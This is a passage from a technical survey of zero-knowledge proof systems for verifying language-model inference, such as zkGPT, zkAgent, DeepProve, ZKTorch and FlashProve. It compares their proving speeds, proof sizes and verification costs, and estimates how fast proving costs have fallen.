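Qu and colleagues tested zkGPT on the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, with an input of 32 tokens. They used a server with a 16-core Intel Xeon processor and 200 GB of memory. The proof was 101 kB and took 0.35 seconds to verify. Two earlier systems had to send 2.24 GB and 6.85 GB of data for GPT-2. Like Mystique, they require the verifier to take part in the proof.

Like zkCNN, zkGPT uses sumcheck for the arithmetic, and adds a lookup argument called Lasso for range checks and exponentials. Most of the range checks come from rounding, so Qu and colleagues looked for roundings the model could do without. If a layer divides 149 by 10 twice and rounds each time, 14.9 becomes 15, and then 1.5 becomes 2. Rounding only at the end turns the exact answer, 1.49, into 1, which is more accurate and takes one range check instead of two. Merging steps this way removed nearly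 half of the roundings in normalization and in GPT-2's activation function, and nearly a third of those in attention.

They also proved steps from different layers at the same time. A model has to compute its layers one after another, but after the run the prover has all the intermediate results and has committed to them, so it doesn't have to follow that order. Keeping all the processor's threads busy this way cut the time for the main sumchecks from 20.3 to 5.7 seconds. A third improvement replaced most multiplications of large field elements with additions, since the model's numbers are small integers.

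These optimizations account for a small part of the gain over ZKML. On the same server, ZKML took 4,026 seconds. zkGPT took 52.3 seconds without the optimizations and 21.8 seconds with them. So the switch from halo2 to sumcheck made proving 77 times faster, and the optimizations made it another 2.4 times faster. Lookups still take 12.1 of the 21.8 seconds.

zkGPT leaves out some steps at the ends of the model. The verifier receives the vectors for the input tokens directly, instead of a proof that the prover looked them up correctly. A verifier who sees enough prompts could collect the vector for every token, so the owner can't keep that part of the model secret. Gailly and colleagues, who developed DeepProve, call zkGPT a "proof-of-concept partial implementation for a single token".

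### One pass over the finished answer

Suppose a buyer offers 80. The seller's agent receives the three-token prompt "Accept eighty ?" and gives the four-token reply "No , ninety ." The model generates this reply in four passes, over 3, 4, 5 and 6 tokens, so proving each pass separately would cover 18 token positions in total.

Attention lets each token use only itself and earlier tokens. The model's calculation at position 4 is the same whether or not positions 5 and 6 exist, so a single pass over the first six tokens reproduces the scores from all four original passes.

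| Position | Token | Positions it can use | Next token to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accept | 1 | – |
| 2 | eighty | 1–2 | – |
| 3 | ? | 1–3 | No |
| 4 | No | 1–4 | , |
| 5 | , | 1–5 | ninety |
| 6 | ninety | 1–6 | . |

If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, the prover shows that "No" has the highest score at position 3, the comma at position 4, and so on. Positions 1 and 2 need no check because the buyer wrote the tokens that follow them. If the provider had changed "No" to "Yes", the check at position 3 would fail, even if the rest of the reply followed naturally from "Yes".

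The prover must also show that attention ignored later tokens. Otherwise, the model could use the word "ninety" when predicting "ninety" from position 5, and the check would be worthless.

The saving grows with the length of the reply. For a 512-token reply to a 32-token prompt, separate passes would cover 147,200 positions, while the single pass covers 543.

When a server generates text, it saves the results for earlier tokens and reads them back instead of recomputing them. A prover could do the same and prove only the new token each time. But it would then have to prove that it read the right saved values, which Gailly and colleagues say adds a lot of overhead. It would also lose most of the benefit of sumcheck, which comes from many tokens sharing the same weights.

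The drawback is that the prover can't finish until the answer is complete. With one proof per token, a verifier could start checking an answer while the model was still writing it.

### zkAgent

Wang and colleagues published zkAgent in February 2026. It proves a complete transcript in one pass, including the steps that zkGPT leaves out: looking up each token's vector, adding information about its position, and choosing the next token. On a 512-token GPT-2 transcript, proving took 0.40 seconds per token, or about 205 seconds in total, and verification took 0.42 seconds.

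Wang and colleagues report that zkAgent's prover is 767 times faster than zkGPT's and its verifier is 10,384 times faster. Both figures compare one zkAgent proof with 512 zkGPT proofs. Dividing by 512 gives per-proof speedups of 1.5 times for the prover and about 20 times for the verifier.

The comparison also implies that zkGPT took about 307 seconds per token, 14 times as long as the 21.8 seconds Qu and colleagues published. Longer inputs explain at least part of the difference, since most of the 512 proofs would cover far more than 32 tokens. The hardware may also have been different, but the abstract of *zkAgent* doesn't specify it.

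Time per position is a fairer way to compare the provers. zkGPT took 21.8 seconds for 32 positions, or 0.68 seconds each, so zkAgent was 1.7 times as fast while proving more of the model. In 2024, zkLLM needed 0.036 seconds per token for a model about the size of GPT-2, although it used a data-center GPU and its code also left out the ends of the model. zkAgent's advance is therefore mainly in what it proves rather than in its speed.

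An AI agent alternates between writing text and calling tools, such as a web search or a program that runs tests. The model then reads each tool's result as part of its input. The model didn't generate those tokens, so the prover has no scores to check them against, and a proof of the model alone would be valid for any result. If a seller's agent looked up a market price of 75, the provider could change it to 95 before the model read it, and the proof would still be valid.

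zkAgent prevents this by requiring a smaller proof for each tool result.

- For data from a website, it uses zkTLS, a method of proving that a particular site sent the data over an encrypted connection.
- For the output of a program, it uses a zkVM, which, like RISC Zero, proves the execution of ordinary programs.

The complete proof ties each result in the transcript to its smaller proof. The website's data could still be wrong, since zkTLS proves only where the data came from.

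Wang and colleagues also tested zkAgent on a real run of a coding assistant. Proving the run, including the tool results, took 99.74 seconds, and verification took 0.28 seconds. The transcript was probably short, since at GPT-2's rate of 0.40 seconds per token, that time is enough for about 250 tokens. A coding agent working on a large program can easily read and write tens of thousands.

Like other integer provers, zkAgent may be unable to prove an honest reply from the floating-point model, and long transcripts make this more likely. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, points out that such failures also leak information. Whether the provider can produce a proof depends on the model's hidden intermediate values, so a verifier can learn something about the model by sending many prompts and recording which proofs fail. Song's system instead checks random samples of the floating-point run, but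 at its default settings a provider could skip almost half the computation and still pass.

### DeepProve

According to its engineering updates, Lagrange Labs extended DeepProve from 10-token runs of GPT-2 to 1,024-token sequences on the same hardware, and then to Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Gailly and colleagues released the DeepProve paper in May 2026, and it appears at that year's CCS security conference. Like zkAgent, DeepProve checks the finished answer instead of proving each step of its generation.

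The paper reports 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, with verification times of 1 to 3.7 seconds. On the project's code page, Gailly and colleagues give slower results for a server with 24 processor cores and 504 GB of memory.

| 512 tokens on the 24-core server | GPT-2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prover time | 7.6 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Throughput | 67 tokens per minute | 27 tokens per minute |
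| Verification time | 1.3 seconds | 4.3 seconds |
| Proof size | 11 MB | 28 MB |

The paper's throughput is about three times as high, possibly because of faster hardware, newer code or a different input length. The 24-core results are safer to use in estimates because the machine is known.

Gemma 3's size is also uncertain. Google released versions with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and neither the paper's abstract nor the code page specifies which one the developers used. It was probably one of the smallest, because proving it took only 2.5 times as long as proving GPT-2. The code page also lists Llama 2 as a working model but gives no proving time for it.

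A DeepProve proof is much larger than zkGPT's 101 kB proof, but it can cover an entire 512-token answer. zkGPT would need 512 proofs for the same answer, totaling about 52 MB.

Gailly and colleagues describe DeepProve as 20 to 60 times faster than earlier systems. Their code page lists zkGPT at about 0.05 tokens per second, or 20 seconds per token, which fits zkGPT's published time for one proof. The zkAgent comparison implies 307 seconds per token for zkGPT. The two baselines therefore differ by a factor of 15, so DeepProve's 60-fold speedup and zkAgent's 767-fold speedup don't show which new prover is faster. Their reported speeds on GPT-2 are similar, at 174 tokens per minute for DeepProve and 150 for zkAgent.

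DeepProve can also divide a proof among several machines, which raises its throughput to 1,855 tokens per minute. If all the machines worked on one 500-token answer at that rate, the proof would take about 16 seconds instead of nearly three minutes. The machines together do at least as much computation as one machine would, but each needs less memory.

Lagrange also runs a network of outside provers that can compute parts of a proof. A prover normally needs the weights for the part it proves, so the network is less suitable for a secret model. The owner of a private negotiating agent would have to use their own machines or trust the people who run the outside provers.

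### Splitting a proof into parts

NanoZK, ZKTorch and ZK-DeepSeek all split the proof of a model into smaller proofs, but they join the parts in different ways.

NanoZK keeps its layer proofs separate and links them with commitments, so the prover can't change the numbers between two layers. An auditor can check only some of the layers. Checking a random half would catch a change to a single layer half of the time. Wang warns that the auditor must choose the layers after the prover has committed to all the intermediate results, since a prover who knew the choice earlier could cheat in the other layers.

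Wang measured NanoZK on one Intel Xeon processor with 64 GB of memory.

| Width of the model | Attention only | Complete layer |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 22 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 128 | 93 seconds | 94 seconds |
| 256 | 184 seconds | out of memory |
| 768 (GPT-2), projected for a GPU | 25 seconds | 68 seconds |

The last row is a projection. Wang uses it to estimate that all 12 layers of GPT-2 would take about 14 minutes on one GPU or two minutes on 12 GPUs.

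Even the projection looks optimistic. Wang says it assumes that proving time grows with the square of the width and that a GPU is 15 to 30 times as fast as the processor. Tripling the width from 256 to 768 would then raise the attention time from 184 to about 1,660 seconds on the processor, or 55 to 110 seconds on a GPU. The projected 25 seconds would require the time to grow only fourfold and the GPU to be 30 times as fast. Running the layers in parallel on one processor made proving only 2.66 times faster, though separate GPUs might do better. Wang also expects verification at this scale to take about six minutes, or 30 seconds with 12 threads.

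*ZKTorch* merges its small proofs by folding them together. Suppose a prover wants to show that 2 + 3 = 5 and 4 + 4 = 8. The verifier picks a random number, say 7, and the prover multiplies the first equation by 7 and adds the second. The verifier then has only one equation to check, 18 + 25 = 43. If the prover had claimed that 4 + 4 = 9, the right-hand side would be 44 and the check would fail. A dishonest prover could make two errors cancel out only by guessing the random number in advance. The real system combines commitments to the numbers instead of the numbers, which stay hidden. Multiplications also produce extra terms, which the prover has to supply.

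An earlier version of this method, called Mira, added one proof at a time to a running total, so merging 1,000 proofs took 999 steps in sequence. ZKTorch can combine any two totals, so it merges the proofs in pairs, then keeps merging the results in pairs, and finishes in 10 rounds. Merging in parallel made proving up to six times faster.

ZKTorch's results for language models are measurements of complete runs, on a server with 64 processor threads and 4 TB of memory.

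| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Prover time | Verification time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 1 | 880 seconds | 27 seconds | 4.9 MB |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 2 | 1,398 seconds | 63 seconds | 6.5 MB |
| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 1 | 2,646 seconds | 100 seconds | 22.9 MB |

With ZKTorch, proving Llama-2-7B took three times as long as proving BERT, an early language model from Google, although Llama-2-7B has 64 times as many parameters. One likely reason is that ZKTorch can process a fixed weight matrix in advance. The time to prove a product with that matrix then depends on the size of the input instead of the number of weights.

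The results still show that proving one token at a time is inefficient. ZKTorch took more than four times as long to prove one token of Llama-2-7B as zkLLM took to prove 2,048 tokens, though zkLLM had the advantage of a GPU.

ZKTorch's speedup over ZKML is less certain. The paper gives 599 seconds for GPT-2, compared with 3,601 seconds for ZKML "within the identical hardware environment". But the original ZKML paper published the same 3,601 seconds for a different model, the small image generator, so the figure may not be a new measurement. Elsewhere, *ZKTorch* gives ZKML's time for GPT-2 as 159 seconds per token, without explaining how this relates to the 3,601 seconds.

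The company Polyhedra reports on its product page that zkPyTorch, a compiler for models written in PyTorch, proves Llama-3 8B in about 150 seconds per token on a single processor core. That is 18 times as fast as ZKTorch was on Llama-2-7B, with far less hardware. But Polyhedra doesn't state there how many tokens each proof covered. If the figure is an average over a long input, it benefits from work shared between tokens, which was not possible in ZKTorch's single-token proof. Polyhedra also reports 2.2 seconds for the small VGG16 that took zkCNN 88.3 seconds in 2021.

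In *OpenLLM*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) also build proofs from reusable parts. They give each basic operation its own non-interactive proof and combine these to match the model's structure, so a new model doesn't need a new proof system. They report proofs that are smaller and take less computation to verify than those of earlier systems.

ZK-DeepSeek merges proofs by recursion. A recursive proof shows that the prover has run the verifier on two other proofs and that both passed. The new proof is about the same size as the old ones, so the prover can repeat this until only one is left. In ZK-DeepSeek, every proof is 32 to 36 kB and takes roughly a third of a second to verify, however many others it combines.

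*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* describes its framework as "capable of supporting extremely large models", including DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. ZK-DeepSeek is a version of that model converted to integers. The paper doesn't report a proof of a complete run, but it gives times for eight separate components on a 24-token input, measured on a desktop workstation with a 24-core Intel processor and 64 GB of memory.

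| Component | Prover time |
|---|---|
| Choosing the experts | 41 minutes |
| Looking up the token vectors | 80 minutes |
| One normalization | 2.8 hours |
| One softmax | 11 hours |
| One matrix product | 57 hours |

About 54 of the 57 hours for the matrix product went into proofs about the weights. According to the paper, the prover can reuse these proofs for later inputs, which would leave less than three hours per product. But the proofs compress the weights with a random number, and reusing them means reusing that number. For example, if the random number is 10 and the method compresses two values *a* and *b* into *a* + 10*b*, then (3, 4) and (13, 3) both give 43. A prover who knows the 10 in advance can look for a wrong result that compresses to the same value as the correct one and so passes the check, which means reuse needs further protection.

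The matrix has only 3.7 million weights. Making the same kind of proof for all 671 billion would take this workstation more than 1,100 years. According to the paper, a GPU version should be faster by several orders of magnitude, but even with a thousandfold speedup the proof would take about a year.

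## Proofs for models of 31 and 400 billion parameters on one GPU, August to November 2026

In the second half of 2026, two developers reported generating proofs for large language models on a single Nvidia H100. In August, the startup Attestable announced a speed of 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion parameters. In November, Anthropic's FlashProve reached about 110 tokens per second for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Outsiders can repeat Anthropic's test because the company published its code, but as of 12 August, Attestable had published nothing they could run.

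### Attestable's figures

According to noze, Attestable measured its prover's speed on a single sequence of about 16,000 tokens, which takes about five minutes at 53 tokens per second. The proofs were 4.6 to 8.3 MB and took 0.16 to 0.65 seconds to verify. Attestable labels the prover an alpha, or early test version.

Without code, a sample proof or even the name of the proof system, nobody outside the company can confirm these results or judge how strong the soundness guarantee is. The guarantee's strength matters because a developer can often make proofs faster and shorter by accepting weaker soundness.

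The speed itself is plausible, because FlashProve does a similar amount of work per second. Gemma 4 31B uses all its parameters for every token, while Maverick uses about 17 billion. Active parameters multiplied by throughput roughly measures the model arithmetic each prover covers per second, and the two results are about 15% apart.

| One H100 | Attestable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 4 31B | Llama 4 Maverick |
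| Active parameters | 31 billion | 17 billion |
| Input | One sequence of 16,000 tokens | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens |
| Throughput | 53 tokens per second | 111 tokens per second |
| Active parameters × throughput | 1.6 trillion per second | 1.9 trillion per second |
| Proof size | 4.6 to 8.3 MB | 18.78 MB |
| Verification time | 0.16 to 0.65 seconds | 17 seconds |

Attestable's advantage in proof size and verification time is harder to assess. Its slowest verification was 26 times as fast as FlashProve's, even though its longest input was 16 times as long as one FlashProve request. A public verifier and one sample proof would be enough to test the claimed advantage.

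### FlashProve and the earlier proof of Maverick

*AViD Workshop 2026* noted that Anthropic had publicly committed to building a prototype of this kind. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team developed FlashProve with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, a company that builds proof systems for blockchains. Constantin quotes Anthropic describing the release as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda".

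Another open-source system, VerInf, had already proved Maverick. 孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, a Chinese account of FlashProve's technical report, gives the results for both.

| Llama 4 Maverick | VerInf | FlashProve, one request |
|---|---|---|
| Prover's machine | DGX Spark, a desktop computer | H100 and 24 CPU cores |
| Tokens | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| Prover time | 14.3 hours | 58 seconds |
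| Proof size | 93.6 GB | 18.78 MB |
| Verification time | 17.7 hours on 20 CPU cores | 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads |

FlashProve's prover was almost 900 times as fast as VerInf's, but some of that difference comes from the H100, which is far more powerful than a desktop machine. Proof size is a better comparison because it does not depend on the hardware. FlashProve's proof is about 1/5,000 the size of VerInf's. On a 100-megabit connection, a customer could download FlashProve's proof in 1.5 seconds, while VerInf's would take about two hours.

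### A proof built from hashes

zkLLM and the halo2 tools commit to numbers with elliptic curves. FlashProve uses hash functions instead, which turn data of any length into a short fingerprint. Razzaq reports that it starts from an interactive oracle proof, a protocol in which the verifier reads only a few randomly chosen positions in the prover's long messages. Hashing then fixes those messages so that the prover can't change them after learning which positions the verifier will read.

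A simplified version with four weights shows how this works.

1. The provider arranges the weights in two rows, (3, 5) and (1, 4). It treats each row as the values of a line at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, which gives the lines 3 + 2*x* and 1 + 3*x*.
2. It extends both lines to *x* = 7, so each row now has eight entries. It hashes each of the eight columns, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash is left. This last hash is the commitment.
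3. Later, the proof needs a combination of the weights, such as the first row plus 10 times the second. Protocols like sumcheck end with a claim of this kind. The prover sends the answer, (13, 45).
4. The verifier picks a random column, say *x* = 5. The prover reveals the two entries in it, 13 and 16, along with the three hashes that connect this column to the commitment.
5. The verifier extends the answer to the same column, which gives 13 + 32 × 5 = 173. The revealed entries give 13 + 10 × 16 = 173, so the check passes.

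If the prover had sent (13, 46), the answer would extend to 178 and the check would fail. Two different lines meet at no more than one point, so a false answer passes in at most one of the eight columns. With ten random columns, the chance of missing a false answer is less than one in a billion. FlashProve is designed for 128-bit security, meaning an attacker would need roughly 2<sup>128</sup> steps to forge a proof.

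The example is not zero-knowledge, because every revealed column contains information about the weights. The prover can hide the weights by mixing in random numbers and not revealing the columns that contain the weights themselves. Suppose a row has one weight, 3, and a random slope of 7. Its line is 3 + 7*x*, which equals 17 at *x* = 2. A verifier who sees only the 17 learns nothing about the weight, since a line through that point could have any weight as its value at *x* = 0. But a second value, such as 10 at *x* = 1, would reveal the slope and therefore the weight.

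Adding more random numbers raises the limit on openings but doesn't remove it. This is probably why one FlashProve commitment covers a limited number of requests, about 16 million.

Hashes are also quick to compute. FlashProve took 39 minutes to commit to 400 billion weights, or about 170 million per second. zkLLM committed to 13 million per second with elliptic curves, although on an older GPU. The provider then keeps about 2.15 GB of files from this step, and each customer downloads about 6.5 MB once.

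According to Razzaq, Anthropic says the hash-based design also resists quantum computers, which could break elliptic-curve commitments. The design's main disadvantage is that its proofs are long, because the verifier has to receive all the opened columns and their hashes. FlashProve's proof is about 100 times as long as zkLLM's was for Llama-2-13B.

### Proving a mixture of experts

In each of Maverick's mixture-of-experts layers, a small router scores 128 blocks of weights, called experts, and sends the token to the highest-scoring one. Every token also passes through one shared expert. FlashProve records only the experts that ran, so the work for each token depends on the 17 billion active parameters. A prover that treated all 128 experts as having run would cover roughly 23 times as many parameters.

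The proof must also show that the router chose correctly. Otherwise, a provider could save memory by sending every token to the same few experts and discarding the rest.

The router's choice of experts must also stay secret, because it depends on the router's weights and the model's internal representation of the text. 孙 reports that FlashProve hides the choice, the weights and the intermediate values from the verifier. The architecture remains public.

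A proof can show that a token went to the right expert without revealing to the verifier which expert it was. Suppose the router gives four experts scores of 0.2, 1.3, 0.9 and −0.4. The prover commits to the scores and to the number 2, for the second expert. Range checks show that the score at the committed position is at least as high as the other three, and a lookup shows that the weights used for this token belong to the expert with the committed number. The length of the proof doesn't reveal the choice either, as long as every token uses exactly one of these experts and they are all the same size.

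Although each token uses few weights, a whole request uses nearly all of them. If the router spreads 1,024 tokens evenly over 128 experts, each expert receives eight. The prover therefore needs access to all 400 billion weights.

### Streaming weights and proving in batches

The weights take up about 232 GB, almost three times the memory of an H100. FlashProve keeps them in the host machine's memory and loads them onto the GPU one segment at a time. It also splits the record of the model's run into segments. The prover therefore needs only one GPU, while the vLLM baseline used eight.

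Requests in a batch share both the work of loading the weights and the opened parts of the weight commitment. Razzaq gives the throughput for three batch sizes, from which the times can be calculated.

| Requests in the batch | Throughput | Time for the batch | GPU time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.41 tokens per second | 59 seconds | 59 seconds |
| 24 | 111.23 tokens per second | 221 seconds | 9.2 seconds |
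| 64 | 123.31 tokens per second | 531 seconds | 8.3 seconds |

These times closely fit a formula of about 51 seconds per batch plus 7 seconds per request. Throughput would therefore level off at about 145 tokens per second however large the batch, and most of the possible gain comes from the first 24 requests. Batches of 64 are also unreliable on GPUs with 80 GB of memory, according to FlashProve's performance guide.

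Reducing the fixed 51 seconds would help most with single proofs. Copying 232 GB to an H100 at 50 GB per second takes about five seconds, so a single pass over the weights can't account for all of that time. The prover must either go through the weights several times or do other work that doesn't depend on the number of requests.

FlashProve doesn't slow down the reply. The provider sends it as usual, and separate hardware later repeats the run from the complete transcript and makes the proof. A customer may therefore act on a tampered reply before finding out that it has no valid proof. If an attacker used the reply to leak secret information, a failed proof would reveal the attack only after the leak had happened.

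### How many tokens does each proof check?

In the main test, each proof checked only one output token. The prover ran the model over a window of 1,024 tokens and showed that the token right after the prompt was the one the committed model ranked highest. The rate of 110 tokens per second counts all 1,024 tokens in the window, but the GPU proved only 24 output tokens in 223 seconds, or about one every nine seconds.

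That would be a poor result if a complete reply needed one proof per token, but the developers also tested proofs that check every token of the reply. 孙 reports that this took no measurable extra time, as expected from a single pass over the finished reply. The main test's batches took between 221 and 226 seconds, so a small increase could have gone unnoticed.

This second test reached 39.1 tokens per second, counting only reply tokens. If a batch of 24 requests again took 223 seconds, each request had a prompt of about 661 tokens and a reply of about 363. The reply rate depends heavily on this split between prompt and reply.

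| Prompt | Reply | Window tokens per second | Checked reply tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,023 tokens | 1 token | 110 | 0.1 |
| 661 tokens | 363 tokens | 110 | 39 |
| 124 tokens | 900 tokens | 110 | 97 |

The headline rate is therefore a fair measure of the prover's work, but the last column shows customers how quickly FlashProve can prove replies.

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, including both the prompt and the reply. A long contract or a detailed set of instructions for a negotiating agent would not fit. Attestable's 16,000-token sequence is an advantage here, if its results hold up.

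### Is 72 to 94 times the right overhead?

The developers compared proving to prefill, the pass in which a server processes a prompt. The overhead was a factor of 72 for a batch of 24, and a factor of 94 against vLLM at the highest load they tested.

FlashProve's overhead would be larger against a better-optimized baseline. At the highest load, vLLM processed about 10,000 tokens per second on each GPU. With two operations per active parameter for each token, that is about 350 trillion operations per second, less than a fifth of the H100's peak of roughly 2,000 trillion for 8-bit numbers. If a provider's own software reached half the peak, the overhead would be about 270. At the full peak, which no real server reaches, it would be about 535.

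The comparison with prefill also leaves out the GPU time needed to generate the reply, so it overstates the overhead for a complete request. Generation usually takes more GPU time per token than prefill. If it took five times as much, a request with 661 prompt tokens and 363 reply tokens would take 2.4 times as much GPU time as prefill for all 1,024 tokens, and an overhead of 72 would fall to 30.

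An overhead of 72 to 94 times is thus a reasonable estimate for batched proofs compared with widely used software, but a particular provider's overhead could be several times higher or lower. Making proofs one at a time takes 6.4 times as much GPU time per request, which raises the range to about 460 to 600 times.

### What the proposed uses would take

Anthropic suggests that a company could use these proofs to show that a model had looked for something and failed to find it. For instance, before releasing new code, the company might prove that a particular model had spent at least a million tokens searching the code for security flaws.

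At 110 tokens per second, one H100 would need about 2.5 hours to prove a million tokens. The 1,024-token limit would split the work into 977 requests. Their proofs would total 18 GB and take more than four and a half hours to verify one after another. If only the tokens the model wrote are counted, proving a million would take about seven hours at the rate in the second test.

These costs are small compared with the damage a serious flaw can cause, but the evidence would be limited. Most programs don't fit in 1,024 tokens, so the model would process only fragments of them. The company would also choose the prompts and could pick ones unlikely to reveal flaws.

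Regulators could use the proofs to check that a provider serves only approved models, or that its chips were running a model at a certain time instead of training a new one. 孙 notes that a proof of inference can't rule out training on other chips at the same time. A regulator would also need to know how many chips the provider has and how much work each can do.

noze describes a competing method that is already in use. With hardware attestation, a machine reports which software it has loaded, and special hardware vouches for that report. Google's Private AI Compute, for example, gives a server its credentials only if the report matches approved values. This avoids the cost of proving, but customers have to trust the hardware and its manufacturer. With a zero-knowledge proof, they only have to trust the mathematics and the verifier's code.

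### What the Lean proofs cover

Claude helped build FlashProve, and Constantin reports that its design choices can be hard to audit. The team therefore wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Pogorelec describes what these checks cover.

| Part of FlashProve | Evidence that it is correct | What people still have to check |
|---|---|---|
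| Protocol | Lean proofs of completeness, soundness and zero knowledge | Whether the theorems describe the intended system |
| Lean verifier | Lean proof that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem | Whether those statements describe the right model |
| C++ verifier, for everyday use | Same result as the Lean verifier on every test proof | Whether the two could differ on other proofs |
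| Prover | No formal proof | All of the code |

Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions are right. For example, if the definition of attention left out the rule that tokens can use only earlier tokens, Lean could still accept a proof about the resulting model, which would not be Maverick. Anthropic provides an interactive visualizer to help people read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper and the code.

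The two verifiers agreed on test proofs, which is good evidence that the C++ version works on ordinary inputs. It is weaker evidence that the C++ version would withstand an attacker, who would look for an unusual proof that only that version accepts. In an important dispute, a customer could run the slower Lean verifier on the same proof.

Errors in the prover mainly put the model's owner at risk, because they can make honest proofs fail or leak the weights. In the earlier example of a hidden weight, a faulty prover might use 0 instead of the random slope of 7. Every entry in the row would then be 3, the weight itself. The proof would still pass, so neither the owner nor an honest customer would have reason to suspect a leak. Prover errors can't make a correct verifier accept a false statement, because soundness holds against any prover, including one designed to cheat.

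## How fast costs have fallen, and how far away frontier models are

Between April 2024 and November 2026, the computing time needed to prove a language model's output fell by a factor of nearly 60, or about fivefold a year. That estimate is based on only two systems, zkLLM and FlashProve. Most other systems ran on different kinds of hardware, handled much smaller models or proved only one token at a time.

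### A common measure

Proving time depends on the length of the text and the size of the model, so the last column of this table divides by both. It gives device-seconds per token per billion active parameters, where a device is one GPU or one computer.

| System and model | Hardware | Active parameters | Tokens | Prover time | Proof size | Verification time | Device-seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
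| ZKML, distilled GPT-2, 2024 | Server, 1 TB of memory | 0.081 billion | 1 | 3,652 s | 28 kB | 19 s | 45,000 |
| zkLLM, Llama-2-13B, April 2024 | A100 | 13 billion | 2,048 | 803 s | 188 kB | 3.95 s | 0.030 |
| ZKTorch, Llama-2-7B, 2025 | Server, 4 TB of memory | 7 billion | 1 | 2,646 s | 22.9 MB | 100 s | 380 |
| zkGPT, GPT-2, August 2025 | 16-core server | 0.124 billion | 32 | 21.8 s | 101 kB | 0.35 s | 5.5 |
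| zkAgent, GPT-2, February 2026 | – | 0.124 billion | 512 | 205 s | – | 0.42 s | 3.2 |
| DeepProve, GPT-2, May 2026 | 24-core server | 0.124 billion | 512 | 456 s | 11 MB | 1.3 s | 7.2 |
| VerInf, Llama 4 Maverick, by November 2026 | DGX Spark | 17 billion | 1,000 | 14.3 hours | 93.6 GB | 17.7 hours | 3.0 |
| Attestable, Gemma 4 31B, August 2026 | H100 | 31 billion | 16,000 | about 300 s | 4.6–8.3 MB | 0.16–0.65 s | 0.0006 |
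| FlashProve, Maverick, one request, November 2026 | H100 | 17 billion | 1,024 | 59 s | 18.78 MB | 17 s | 0.0034 |
| FlashProve, Maverick, batch of 24, November 2026 | H100 | 17 billion | 24 × 1,024 | 221 s | 18.78 MB each | 17 s each | 0.0005 |

Sun and colleagues report that zkLLM took 803 seconds to generate a proof for 2,048 tokens on a model with 13 billion parameters, which is 0.030 seconds per token per billion parameters. Razzaq reports that FlashProve proves 111.23 tokens per second, or about 0.0090 seconds per token. Dividing by 17 billion parameters gives 0.00053 seconds per token per billion parameters.

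The measure makes ZKML and ZKTorch look especially slow because they proved only one token. It also makes provers of small models look slow. zkLLM needed 0.29 device-seconds for OPT-125M, nearly ten times its 0.030 for Llama-2-13B, so the three GPT-2 systems should be compared with the OPT-125M figure. They are still 11 to 25 times slower by that comparison, but zkGPT and DeepProve ran on ordinary processors, which could explain much of their gap.

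### The rate of decline

zkLLM and FlashProve are easier to compare because both proved long texts on a data-center GPU with models of similar active size. The drop from 0.030 to 0.00053 is a factor of 57 over 30 months. That works out to 57<sup>12/30</sup>, or 5.0, per year, which means that the cost halved about every five months. Attestable's figures would give almost the same annual rate, though outsiders can't yet confirm them.

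Part of the drop comes from newer hardware. An H100 reads its memory about twice as fast as the 40 GB A100 that zkLLM used, and performs about 1.5 times as many ordinary integer operations per second. Halving the improvement factor is therefore a reasonable correction.

Batching accounts for a larger part.

| Comparison with zkLLM | Total drop | Drop per year |
|---|---|---|
| FlashProve, batch of 24 | 57-fold | 5.0-fold |
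| Batch of 24, corrected for the GPU | 29-fold | 3.8-fold |
| FlashProve, one request | 9-fold | 2.4-fold |
| One request, corrected for the GPU | 4.5-fold | 1.8-fold |

Costs have fallen about fourfold a year for someone who proves a large volume of traffic, but less than twofold a year for someone who needs a single proof. The single-proof comparison is somewhat unfair to FlashProve, because even one request needs nearly all of Maverick's 400 billion weights. A model with 17 billion parameters in total would probably have lower fixed costs.

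Two other differences favor FlashProve. Its text was half as long, which halves the attention work per token. It also proved a model with 4-bit weights, while zkLLM used a scale of 16 bits. But FlashProve's proofs also cover the choice of the next token, which probably adds little work, and they don't require the verifier to take part.

### Why the advertised speedups are larger

*Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives FlashProve's speedup over earlier methods as 5,500-fold. This matches the ratio of VerInf's 14.3 hours to FlashProve's 9.3 seconds per request in a batch of 24. Batching accounts for a factor of about six. The remaining factor of 890 comes partly from faster hardware, since an H100 reads its memory about 12 times as fast as VerInf's desktop computer. If memory speed limited both provers, better methods would account for a factor of about 70.

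The same report says verification is up to 5,000 times more efficient, but that figure is the ratio of the proof sizes. The ratio of the verification times is about 3,700.

zkAgent's speedups over 512 zkGPT proofs, 767-fold for proving and 10,384-fold for verification, would fall to about 54-fold and 430-fold if each zkGPT proof took only as long as Qu and colleagues reported. These lower figures are probably too low, because most of the 512 inputs would be longer than the 32 tokens they tested.

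Attestable runs at 53 tokens per second on an H100, while zkPyTorch takes 150 seconds per token on a single processor core, with a different model. Because the hardware and models differ, noze warns that the roughly 8,000-fold difference in speed doesn't measure progress.

The 185-fold speedup that Qu and colleagues report for zkGPT over ZKML is more reliable than any of these, because both systems ran the same model on the same server.

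### Faster provers, longer proofs

zkLLM's proof for 2,048 tokens was 188 kB, while FlashProve's for 1,024 tokens is 18.78 MB. Since 1,024 tokens of English take up about 4 kB as plain text, the proof is more than 4,000 times as long as the text it covers.

The main reason is the switch from elliptic curves to hashes. zkLLM uses a scheme called Hyrax, which turns a list of numbers into a point on an elliptic curve, called a commitment. Adding the commitments to two lists gives the commitment to their sum. This lets the verifier combine commitments without seeing the numbers, so the prover can repeatedly reduce a claim about a list to a claim about a list half as long. A billion numbers need about 30 of these steps, and each step adds two 48-byte points to the proof, for a total of about 3 kB.

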